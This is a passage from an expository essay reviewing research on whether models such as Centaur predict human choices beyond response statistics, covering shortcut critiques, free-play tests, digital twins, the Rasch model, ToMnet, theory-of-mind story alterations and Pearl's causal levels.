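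Reading code is even less like playing slot machines. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) used nine published studies in which programmers did tasks such as working out what a piece of code prints or rating how readable it is. Centaur predicted the programmers' responses better than Llama did.

None of these situations were in Psych-101, but they may have been in the enormous amount of text used to train Llama. That text may well have included exam questions, programming puzzles and descriptions of famous experiments. Because Centaur and Llama share this background, comparing them isolates what the ten million choices added. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the rest of Centaur's performance was real transfer and how much came from similar material in Llama's training text.

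### Why unseen experiments are the harder test

A model can predict unseen people well without being good at much else. Oh and Gobet (*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, 2026) show this by training fourteen much smaller language models on Psych-101. Their main comparison uses eight of these models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, which could all process equally long sessions.

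On unseen people in the Psych-101 experiments, the eight models' errors ranged from 0.509 to 0.537 nats, which means the best model typically gave the actual choice a probability of 60% and the worst gave it 58%. Centaur, as Oh and Gobet reproduced it, scored 0.524, in the middle of this range. This differs from the 0.44 above because they average over tasks rather than over single responses. On 18 experiments that none of the models had trained on, the errors of the same eight ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the typical probability fell from 45% for the best model to 36% for the worst. This spread of 0.244 nats is nearly nine times the spread of 0.028 on unseen people.

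The higher errors on the new experiments don't prove that these experiments are harder, since they may offer more options. The spread between the models' errors is better evidence. On familiar experiments, the models seem to be close to a noise ceiling, the lowest possible error given how randomly people behave. If someone picks one option 80% of the time and is otherwise unpredictable, a model that knows this exactly still has an average error of 0.50. Once several models are near that limit, a better model can reduce the error only slightly.

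Even a small model can reach the limit on familiar experiments because its training data include thousands of earlier participants doing them. In a new experiment, a model has to infer from the text which learned regularities apply, and larger models do this better. After training on Psych-101, a tenfold increase in model size within the Qwen family improved predictions by 0.014 nats for unseen people and 0.104 nats for unseen experiments. For the Llama family, the improvements were 0.026 and 0.172 nats.

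Oh and Gobet also compared their fourteen models, which had trained on millions of human choices from Psych-101, with the best language model in their study that had not trained on that dataset. All fourteen predicted unseen people better than this 14-billion-parameter model did, but only three predicted unseen experiments better.

More participants would help little. When Oh and Gobet repeatedly doubled the number of training sessions while keeping all 160 experiments, their largest model improved by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and finally 0.008 nats. They suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more, but they did not vary the range. They also note that the plateau might come from the training method failing to extract everything in Psych-101, rather than from human randomness.

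*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) describes Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with 208,021 participants, 25.9 million responses, and more children and countries. The paper also tests Centaur on the Psych-201 tasks that were absent from Psych-101. Centaur had lower prediction error than its base model, with an average effect size of 0.28 and a standard error of 0.10. This effect size is the difference in error divided by how much errors vary. By convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so the transfer to new experiments is real but not large.

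Most of that paper is about ordinary language models. A base model has only learned to continue text. Companies then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which teaches it to follow requests or to reason correctly. Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every comparison, with average effects of 0.11 for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. In the Qwen family, the negative effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, although the base models kept improving.

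Binz and colleagues found that assistants' top choice matched people's responses less often than before, so committing too strongly to the most likely answer cannot alone explain why assistants predict people worse. Predictions worsened most in tasks on language and reasoning, where people make characteristic errors that an assistant learns to avoid, so an assistant's skill at a task is a poor guide to how well it predicts people doing that task.

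### Does Centaur use the task?

Several critics think Centaur scores well by using a shortcut. People tend to repeat or alternate their choices, so after five J presses in a row, a network can predict another J without using any information about what J means. Such a network would do well on unseen people and unseen experiments, but it would be closer to a table of response statistics than its scores suggest, because it would have learned only how sequences of key presses usually continue.

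Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, tested Centaur with the history of choices but not the task, and with the task but not the history. Given only the history, Centaur still predicted choices better than the specialist models. In other tasks, it did worse than those models without the history. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

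In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur fits people best and altered their text in three ways. In one of these tasks, people learn which kinds of tree grow well in which of two gardens. Liu and Ding first deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, choices and points. They then replaced the instructions with a false rule that the model should always answer J. Finally, they deleted everything except the choices.

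Without instructions or with the false rule, Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks. When given only the choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions and relies on superficial cues, but they also found that each change made its predictions significantly worse.

The result with the false rule is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people in the record had never received that rule and regularly pressed other keys. A good predictor of those people should disregard the instruction after a few trials. Deleting the instructions has a similar problem, because anyone could infer most of the task from the remaining text, which includes the tree that appeared, the key the person pressed and the points it earned. The choices-only result is stronger evidence, since the task can't be inferred from the choices alone.

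Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a whole session alone, with each of its own choices added to the history for the next, instead of predicting a person's next choice from that person's earlier ones. Suppose someone picks option A for 55 trials, notices that B now pays better, and picks B for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts the same choice as last time is right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. If the rule played alone, it would never respond to the change in payoffs, because it doesn't use them.

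In one of their tasks of this kind, two options paid off 80% and 20% of the time, and the odds swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it kept choosing the same option to the end, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play was closer to the target. The target was a simulated learner rather than human data, so the task shows that a model can predict choices better than another model and still reproduce them less well when it plays alone, but it doesn't show exactly how far Centaur is from people.

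The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur had trained on this task and predicted people's choices about as well as the specialist model, but when it played the task itself, it did not explore more with six choices left. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people discover a hidden sorting rule, which later changes without warning. Centaur had not trained on this test. It stuck to old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people do, and a specialist model beat it at both prediction and free play.

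Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play the horizon task alone and were satisfied with the result. It earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and seemed to explore about as much. Binz and colleagues looked at total reward and a fitted measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues tracked how often players chose the better machine at each point in the session. A player can earn a human-like total by playing as no human would, but this doesn't fully explain why one team found human-like exploration and the other did not.

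Free play is the more relevant test for the network imagined at the outset, which takes a description of a stranger and a new message but has no record of the stranger's last fifty choices to correct its predictions. Free play also matters to scientists who use Centaur in place of participants. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), for example, ran each experiment its system designed on 25 people simulated by Centaur, then tested the resulting theories against data from ten human experiments.

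### What masking the content does

Oh and Gobet tested for shortcuts on more experiments and with finer changes to the text. They compared the full text with three altered versions: one without instructions, one with only the choices and a bare statement of the available keys, and a new one that masks content. Masking keeps the layout of every trial but replaces the particulars, so a small white triangle becomes "a shape" and 50 points become "some points". A model that relies only on the layout and the sequence of choices should do as well on the masked text as on the full text.

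They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives each change:

R = (ln k − error after the change) / (ln k − original error)

Here k is the number of options and ln k is the error from guessing evenly among them. With two options, guessing gives an error of 0.693. If a model's error is 0.50 on the full text and 0.53 with the instructions deleted, then R = 0.163/0.193, or about 0.84, so the model keeps about 84% of its advantage over guessing.

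Across 27 experiments and eight models, the average R was 0.84 without instructions. It fell to −0.12 with the content masked and to −0.26 with only the choices. In the invented task, these values correspond to errors of about 0.72 and 0.74, slightly worse than guessing. Masking the content accounted for 75.7% of the drop from the full text to the choices alone, removing the instructions for 12.5%, and removing the layout for 11.7%.

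This is strong evidence against the idea that the sequence of choices is enough, and it explains the earlier results fairly well. The instructions do matter little, as Liu and Ding found. Oh and Gobet say that the choice history works well on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not on average. Critics who looked at a handful of tasks, some chosen because Centaur did best on them, saw a pattern that holds only for some experiments.

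However, an R below zero makes the exact percentages a bit suspect. A model with no useful information could score zero by giving every option the same probability. These models did worse, so the altered text must have led to confident wrong predictions. Their training data had no sessions full of "some points", and part of the 75.7% may come from the strangeness of the text rather than from the missing information. The tests also used Oh and Gobet's smaller models, not Centaur, though Lehmen and colleagues found something similar for Centaur on program comprehension. Compared with Llama, Centaur depended less on earlier responses and benefited more from information about the task.

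A model might use the content and still treat every session as a sequence, even when the order of trials is irrelevant. Oh and Gobet attribute this concern to Namazova and colleagues and to René Schlegelmilch and Lenard Dome, and tested it by shuffling earlier trials. Shuffling hardly changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out from unrelated sets of three objects. It did change them in an experiment where people chose between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, as it should, because each offer depended on the previous answer. Schlegelmilch and Dome also question whether such models can handle conditions with more extreme outcomes than any in Psych-101, and Oh and Gobet agree that this remains untested.

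The strongest version of the shortcut criticism, that the models ignore everything except past choices, is wrong. But the models still fail in free play, because a model can use the shapes and points in each trial to predict the next choice and still drift away from human behavior when its choices aren't corrected.

### Prediction without explanation

Some critics would object even if Centaur passed all these tests. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to specify mechanisms, such as how a memory fades or how a reward strengthens a habit. Centaur specifies none. They describe it as a step toward a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition".

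Their best argument is that a theory of memory should rule out some results. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to recall events more easily as time passes, but a network like Centaur could learn to predict such data as readily as it learned real data. If it can fit any regular pattern, its fit to human patterns doesn't explain why people have those patterns and not others.

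This is right about the method, but less clearly right about the trained network, which has learned some patterns and not others. In one of Binz and colleagues' tests, Centaur played a participant who had to predict the choices of either people or an artificial agent in economic games. It was right 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the agent, and human participants show the same kind of gap. So the trained network has learned human-like expectations from data, but nobody can tell from the network why humans have them.

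In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of how the two-step task works, without training them on it. These models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the differences were not statistically significant. If several quite different systems predict the same behavior equally well, we can't tell from their predictions which of them, if any, works as people do.

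Accurate predictions can still help with explanation. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) uses Centaur to find faults in simpler models. In its main example, people judge which of two products is better from the ratings of several experts, some more reliable than others. The method compares Centaur with a simple, readable model and picks out the choices that Centaur predicted much better. A choice that Centaur can predict is not random, so the readable model must be missing something. Oh and Gobet see this as the proper role for such networks, within the kinds of experiment the networks were trained on. They do not claim that their own models explain how a choice comes about.

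The objection has less force when the question is whether a system goes beyond response statistics. A system could do that by predicting what new people do in new situations, however it works internally. Namazova and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins without modeling how they fold.

### Average effects and named individuals

In most of these tests, the model was given part of a session. In many practical uses, it has less data. A campaign may want to know how the public, or one particular voter, will react to a message before anyone has seen it. A model can predict the public's reaction well and still predict the individual voter's poorly.

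A model can predict average responses much better than individual ones, as the earlier example of Nora's website shows. Message effects there had a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, while people's true chances of clicking had an overall standard deviation of about 7.1. Suppose a model predicts every message's effect exactly but makes the same prediction for everyone who sees a given message. Its predictions correlate perfectly with the messages' average click rates, but their correlation with people's true chances of clicking is only 3/7.1, or about 0.42. Because each person either clicks or doesn't, the correlation with actual clicks is lower still, at about 0.1 when the click rate is near 10%. A researcher could truthfully report any of these three correlations for the same model.

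Published results show a similar decline as predictions become more specific. *The AI interviewer* (Panfilova, Bolshev and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several of them. Chen and colleagues had language models predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments in economics, and the predictions were right about 78% of the time. Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 in place of participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects (average differences between conditions) but only 47% of the interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, and it got the sizes of effects wrong.

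The person-by-message effects on Nora's website are interactions, and a system must predict these effects to choose different messages for different people. Part of the gap between 76% and 47% may come from unreliable measurements in the original studies, because researchers need many more participants to measure an interaction reliably than to measure an average.

A "digital twin" is a model meant to respond as one particular person would. Park and colleagues built more than a thousand of them from long interviews. According to Panfilova and colleagues, these twins reproduced the interviewees' answers to the General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, nearly as reliably as the interviewees themselves did when they retook it two weeks later.

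Comparing twins with people's own consistency is sensible, because people who change their answers within two weeks limit how accurate any prediction could be. But the comparison can hide how little information the twin has about the person. Suppose 70% of people agree with a statement, and people repeat their own answer 80% of the time. A model that predicts "agree" for everybody is right 70% of the time, which is 88% as good as the people themselves, even though it has no information about anyone in particular. The stricter test from the bandit's table applies here too. A twin's predictions have to differ correctly from one person to the next, so the twin needs to beat a model that gives everyone the most common answer.

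Shorter descriptions of participants seem to add almost nothing to prediction, at least in laboratory tasks. Binz and colleagues ran a large test of this with the personal data in Psych-201. Before each session, they inserted a short mock interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, any clinical diagnosis and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect on prediction ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, depending on the model. It was negligible even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behavior.

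Age and education may still be relevant to behavior. The transcripts also contain the person's earlier choices, and after twenty rounds with a slot machine, those choices may already provide most of the information that age could. The models had also never learned to use such descriptions for prediction. Kolluri and colleagues trained Socrates, a family of models, to do this using 210 survey experiments with 400,491 participants. In one version of the training, the model received a description of a person and compared answers to the same question under the same conditions from people with different demographics. It learned to prefer the answer from the person described. Oh and Gobet report that this method predicted individual responses better than ordinary fine-tuning.

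Park's interviews, the short descriptions in Psych-201 and the training of Socrates differ too much to be ranked on one scale. They do suggest that predicting individuals takes either a lot of information about each person or training that rewards telling people apart. Predicting averages accurately requires neither, which is presumably why models achieved it first. For example, when Centaur played the two-step task freely, it reproduced the range of strategies found in people, some of whom plan ahead, some of whom repeat whatever was rewarded, and some of whom do a mixture of both. But a simulated crowd can have the right mix of planners and repeaters without showing which real people are planners and which are repeaters.

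Testing whether a network can use a person's behavior in one situation to predict their behavior in a new one requires data from the same people across many different tasks. Psych-101 and Psych-201 don't allow this test because no participant can be traced from one experiment to another. If someone makes cautious choices in a gambling task, for example, researchers can't use these data to check whether a network given those choices would predict that the same person will be cautious in other tasks.

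## Compositional structure in predictions of people

Prospect theory transferred well to new lotteries because its formula treats prizes and probabilities as separate parts that can be combined in any way. A system that also represented people and messages as separate parts could predict how a familiar person will react to a familiar kind of message, even if its data doesn't include that pairing.

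### Ann, Bob, flattery and threats

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), call this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think certain others. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that thoughts have parts, which the mind can rearrange. Gareth Evans had proposed a similar requirement, the generality constraint, in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under this constraint, a thinker who can think that Ann is happy, and who has the idea of being tall, must also be able to think that Ann is tall.

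If a system can predict how Ann responds to flattery and how Bob responds to threats, it should also be able to predict how Ann responds to threats. This requirement is stronger than Evans's constraint, which is about which thoughts someone can have, whether true or false. A system could satisfy his constraint by giving the same guess for every untried combination. A useful test requires the prediction of Ann's response to threats to be more accurate than one that ignores either Ann or the threat.

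Two observations are also too few for that. If Ann usually gives in to flattery, she may be easy to sway, or flattery may work on everybody. The system needs another observation to connect the two cases, such as Bob's reaction to flattery.

### The Rasch model

The simplest predictor that combines parts in this way comes from school testing. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published it in 1960. It gives each person a number θ and each test item a difficulty b, and the probability of a correct answer is

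P = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

A person with θ = 1 has a probability of 0.73 on an item with b = 0 and 0.27 on an item with b = 2. The formula works equally well if the items are attempts at persuasion and P is the probability that the person gives in:

| Person | Flattery (b = 0) | Threats (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann (θ = 1) | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Bob (θ = −1) | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Any three of these cells determine the fourth. The log odds, ln(P/(1−P)), equal θ − b, so they are 1 for Ann and flattery, −1 for Bob and flattery, and −3 for Bob and threats. Bob's value falls by 2 from flattery to threats, so Ann's must also fall by 2, from 1 to −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. For 1,000 people and 50 messages, the model has 1,050 parameters, whereas a table of every combination has 50,000 cells.

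A Rasch model needs less data because it assumes that if flattery works better than threats on one person, it works better on everyone, which may be false. Suppose Bob gives in to threats 73% of the time and Ann still gives in to them 27% of the time. From the other three cells, the model would predict that Ann gives in to threats 95% of the time. It has no term for person-by-message effects, such as the one that made Nora the nurse respond to hospital news. A larger model could give each person two numbers, one for flattery and one for threats, but it would need more data on each person.

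θ also probably does not stand for anything mental. Psychologists call it ability when the items are arithmetic problems, and an advertiser might call it persuadability. But the mathematics would be the same if an engineer hung 50 weights on each of 1,000 ropes, recorded which weights each rope held, and fitted the formula with θ as the strength of the rope.

If everyone has seen the same 50 messages, two people with the same number of clicks get the same θ, regardless of which messages they clicked. The model therefore represents each person only by a click count, rescaled so that it can be combined with the message's number. The logistic regression that Jung and An fitted to headlines also combines parts, because a word contributes the same weight to every headline it appears in. So compositional structure can't be enough to turn response statistics into a model of minds.

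Unlike a belief or a fear, θ does not change in response to events. If a friend tells Ann that the flatterer is after her money, her θ stays at 1 and the model still predicts 0.73.

### One inner variable instead of eighty links

Suppose a system has learned how ten cues, such as a photograph of a burglary or a warning about a deadline, affect eight reactions, such as reading to the end or buying a lock. If it links every cue directly to every reaction, it needs 80 links. If all the cues act through a single inner variable, such as fear, it needs only 18: ten from the cues to fear and eight from fear to the reactions.

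In 1996, the psychologist Andrew Whiten used this kind of reduction in rules to distinguish reading minds from reading behavior. On his account, an observer reads minds when it treats many situations as causes of one state, and that state as the cause of many actions. Psychologists call such a state an intervening variable. *Snipping or Editing?* describes how proponents of the disputed claim that chimpanzees read minds use the same argument, that one attributed mental state covers behaviors that would otherwise each need their own rule.

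The two arrangements lead to different predictions. If the burglary photograph raises fear by 3 units and the deadline raises it by 2, and each unit of fear adds 2 percentage points to reading and 1 point to buying a lock, then the photograph adds 6 points to reading and 3 to buying a lock, while the deadline adds 4 and 2. Every cue has to affect the reactions in the same proportions. An experimenter who has measured the effects of all ten cues on one reaction, and of one of those cues on the other seven reactions, can therefore use these 17 effects to calculate the remaining 63. With separate links, the experimenter could not calculate any of the 63 from those 17.

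Reactions to a single cue are also informative. Suppose the photograph frightens half of its viewers, and that each of two reactions occurs in 80% of frightened viewers and 20% of the others. Each reaction then occurs in half of all viewers. The two would occur together in 25% of viewers if they were unrelated, but in 34% if fear were their only connection. An intervention would be a stronger test. A drug that reduces fear should weaken all eight reactions to all ten cues, but there would be no reason to expect this if each cue were linked separately to each reaction.

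Even if the data pass all these tests, they show only that the reactions share a cause, which might be fear, general excitement, or having a free evening.

The philosopher Elliott Sober raises a more basic caution in *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds*, where he analyzes the saving in parameters with the Akaike information criterion. This criterion estimates how well a model will predict new data from the same source. In his version, a model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the old data after fitting, minus the number of adjustable parameters. The table of separate effects has 80 parameters and the fear model has 17, because one of its 18 numbers only sets the unit of fear. The table therefore scores higher only if its log probability exceeds the fear model's by more than 63.

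This makes parsimony a matter of evidence rather than taste, but it is evidence of predictive accuracy, not necessarily of truth. Sober points out that a model known to be false can sometimes be expected to predict better than one known to be true. If the fitted table fits better than the fear model by 0.001 per observation, the fear model gets the higher score with 50,000 observations and the table gets it with 100,000. The ranking changes because of the sample size, so it doesn't show whether fear exists.

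Sober also notes that the formula penalizes parameters, not causes, so a model with fewer links isn't always simpler. If every cue had the same effect on every reaction, a model with 80 links would need only one parameter. To estimate how belief affects action, he has to assume that the experimental situation fixes the animal's belief with certainty, because no one can observe a belief directly. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck similarly concludes that model selection explains why intervening variables are useful but doesn't provide a way to test for them.

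### A network that predicts other agents

Whiten's argument is about variables that a scientist writes into a model, but a network might instead learn such variables from behavior alone. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues at DeepMind made an early attempt at this in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018). They trained a network called ToMnet to predict the behavior of agents, small programs that moved around a grid in search of colored objects. The network is named after "theory of mind", psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others.

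ToMnet has three parts. The character net turns an agent's behavior in past episodes into a short list of numbers meant to describe what the agent is generally like. The mental state net turns the agent's moves so far in the current episode into a second list. The prediction net uses both lists and the current grid to predict the agent's next move, the object it will end up taking, and the squares it will visit. The names describe the designers' intentions, because training rewards only good predictions and doesn't require the second list to describe a mental state.

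In one experiment, ToMnet predicted three kinds of agents (blind, sighted without memory, and sighted with memory), each of which preferred one of four objects. It trained on 120 agents and then predicted the behavior of 120 new ones, and it did best with both the character net and the mental state net. Rabinowitz and colleagues found no clear structure in the numbers the character net produced for each agent until they added a penalty on how much information those numbers could hold. Two of the numbers then represented the kind of agent and two others its preferred object, which looks like representation by reusable parts. However, all twelve combinations of kind and preference appeared in training, so the experiment didn't test whether ToMnet could predict an agent with a combination that was absent from training.

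The false-belief experiment came closer. In the Sally-Anne test, the classic version for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. A child passes the test by saying that Sally will look in the basket. In the grid version, an agent saw its preferred object, walked away to reach a required square, and then came back for the object. Sometimes the objects swapped places when the agent reached that square. The agent could see only two squares in each direction, so it noticed nearby swaps and changed course, but after a distant swap it headed for the object's old location.

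ToMnet's input included the whole grid, even swaps that the agent did not see. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would react much more to nearby swaps than to distant ones, but it also predicted some effect from distant swaps, which did not change the agent's next move. The pattern was qualitatively the same when ToMnet's training data contained no swaps.

A later replication in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) also predicted agents accurately in a Sally-Anne test, but attributes this to patterns in the training data, around 10% of which consisted of false-belief cases. The original ToMnet did not need such cases, but it could still have made its predictions without representing anything like a belief. A network that had learned to give little weight to squares far from the agent would also predict a weak reaction to distant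 swaps. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter could let the agent learn about a distant swap in some other way, such as by a signal, which would change the agent's belief without changing its distance from the objects.

### Belief stories with one detail changed

An experimenter can run this kind of test on a language model by editing a sentence to change how a character learns something. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, did this with two stories after GPT-3.5 had answered questions about them correctly. In one, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label, so she should believe the bag contains chocolate. In the other, a Sally-Anne story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out.

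Ullman's eight alterations use only familiar ideas, such as transparent plastic or a trusted friend, and each one should change the answer. GPT-3.5 kept giving the old one:

| Alteration | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam what is inside | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
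| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine answers 100 small multiplications correctly and then fails on 213 × 261, it has probably memorized the small ones, and nobody should conclude that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply.

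Some of the failures have a narrower explanation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) added one missing step at a time to stories about a transparent container. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time on the basic version, where guessing would give 50%. Saying that anyone could see inside didn't help. Accuracy rose to 40% when the story said that the character looked at the container, and to 90% when it added that she recognized what was inside. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports later work in which spelling out such physical consequences also removed many errors.

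This suggests that GPT-4 could infer a character's belief from what she had recognized, but often failed to infer what she would recognize. However, accuracy still rose to 56% when the added sentence said instead that she "visualizes" what was inside, which reveals much less about her knowledge. About half of the improvement may therefore come from drawing attention to the contents.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite an experiment in which human participants also did worse on the altered versions of these stories, though much less so than the models. They conclude that a more elaborate story may test memory or physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs. This qualifies Ullman's own earlier argument.

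Models released in 2025 do much better on most of the alterations. Because the original stories may have entered training data, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new stories for each of seven alterations, leaving out the question about Mark. They scored answers from 0 to 1, with half credit for partly correct reasoning. Four of the systems they tested write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the fifth was Claude with this feature switched off. The averages separate sharply:

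| Model | Four bag alterations and the phone call | Transparent containers and objects on top of them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 1.00 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Grok-3-mini | 0.90 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0.70 | 0 |

The models nearly always got the transparent bag right but nearly always got the transparent containers in the Sally-Anne stories wrong. This appears to be the failure of systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn described, since a system with a reusable rule about seeing through containers would apply it in both cases. In one story, a flower ends up in plain view on top of a suitcase. In its reasoning summary, Claude classified this as a classic false-belief task and predicted that the returning character would look on the chest where he left the flower.

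De Haan and colleagues suggest that these stories are hard for models because a reader has to picture the room. The wording may matter too. A character holding a bag is obviously looking at it, but one who has just walked in may head for the old place before noticing anything, so the expected answer is less certain. With only two stories per alteration and no human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the stories themselves.

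Larger sets of belief tasks also give mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 scored slightly above chance on stories from ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories that are difficult for models. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher than human participants on false-belief tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 21 points lower.

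Outperforming people at these tasks is different from predicting their answers, which are often wrong. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models predicted how the average participant would respond to a story with four containers instead of two. Alice leaves her violin in the blue container, and her sister moves it to the red one while Alice is out. GPT-5 predicted 80–85% for blue, but the participants' actual figure was 59–71%, depending on the version.

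Between 46% and 62% of GPT-5's reasoning records included research findings, such as that 80–90% of people choose the original container. Those findings mostly come from experiments with two containers, so GPT-5 seems to have applied a memorized response statistic to a case it doesn't fit. Only 15–21% of the records included the actual reason for people's errors, which is that knowing where the violin is influences their answer about Alice.

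### Composed outputs without composed representations

Even if a future model passed every altered story and also predicted people's mistakes, that would not show that it represents beliefs as reusable parts. Hu and colleagues distinguish the claim that a model gives the same answers as people from the claim that it reaches them by the same kind of computation, because researchers often conflate the two. They imagine a program that stores the correct answer to each multiplication problem it gets wrong, so its score keeps rising even though it never learns to multiply.

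Ullman had the same worry about his own alterations, since publishing them lets developers train on them. A model trained on enough examples might have stored something similar to every likely new story. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing an openly available model that its developers can no longer change, as Hu and colleagues recommend, but its training data may still include many similar stories.

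The Rasch model shows that systems with the same outputs can have very different representations. An engineer could fit it to 1,000 people and 50 messages, write all 50,000 predicted probabilities into a table, and throw away the model's 1,050 fitted parameters. The table would give the same predictions, including for Ann and threats, a pair that never occurred in the data, so comparing predictions for these people and messages could not distinguish the table from the model.

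The two behave differently when something changes. If Ann becomes harder to persuade, the engineer can lower her θ and all 50 predictions about her fall together, whereas in the table someone has to correct each one separately. We can test a network similarly by teaching it one new fact about a person and checking whether its other predictions about that person change as they should. A network that passed would have some shared representation of the person, though that might be as simple as θ.

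## Counterfactual accuracy

If a model changes all its predictions about Ann when one fact about her changes, its user can ask what Ann would do if things were different. Experiments can directly answer some kinds of what-if questions but cannot fully answer others, so "counterfactually accurate" needs a narrower meaning before it can serve as a test.

### Three levels in one experiment

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). Association concerns what we can expect given what we see. Intervention concerns what will happen if we do something. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened if we had acted differently.

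Suppose a charity asks people to sign a petition, using message A or message B. Half the people on its list have signed petitions before and half are newcomers. They sign at these rates:

| Message | Past signers | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 20% |

At first the staff choose who gets which message, and they send A mostly to newcomers. If newcomers make up 90% of those who get A and 10% of those who get B, then 44% of people sign after A and 56% after B. The association is real, since someone who got B is more likely to have signed, but it is a bad guide to which message to send, because A works better both for newcomers and for everyone else.

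The charity then assigns messages by coin toss, and 60% sign after A and 40% after B. Pearl writes the 60% as P(sign | do(A)), where "do" means that someone set the message from outside. The 44% from the earlier records is P(sign | A).

A woman gets B and doesn't sign. Whether she would have signed if the coin had fallen the other way is a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) explains that interventional questions typically look forward and counterfactual ones look back, and that answering a question at any level requires information from that level or a higher one. The staff could calculate the 60% and 40% figures from their early records by giving past signers and newcomers equal weight. But they would have to assume that nothing else about people affected both the choice of message and the response, and the records don't contain that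 information.

The two-message bandit is already at the level of intervention, because Thompson sampling chooses a message at random without using any facts about the visitor. Its averages tend to be slightly too low, because the algorithm shows a message less after an unlucky run and so has less chance to correct the average. They can also mislead if the audience changes while the traffic shares are shifting. Otherwise, the click table correctly estimates what would happen if everyone saw A, which a much larger model trained on ordinary records may get wrong. The table has no data on messages the site hasn't tried, or on what a particular visitor would have done with the other message.

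### The same person with the other message

The coin-toss experiment leaves open how many people would sign after A but not after B. Here are three populations that would all produce 60% and 40%:

| Population | Only A works | Both work | Only B works | Neither works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A works on everyone B works on | 20% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| The two reactions are unrelated | 36% | 24% | 16% | 24% |
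| A and B work on different people | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The share of people who would yield to A but not to B can therefore be anything from 20% to 60%. A million more participants wouldn't narrow the range, because each would show a reaction to only one message. In general, if A persuades a fraction a of people and B persuades a fraction b, the fraction persuaded only by A is at least a − b (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and 1 − b.

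The difference matters to anyone replacing B with A, because nobody in the first population stops signing, while in the last, 40% of people stop and a different 60% start. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) studies this problem for companies that test changes to their websites. If half of users click with the old design and half click with the new one, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every user who clicked stop and every user who didn't click start.

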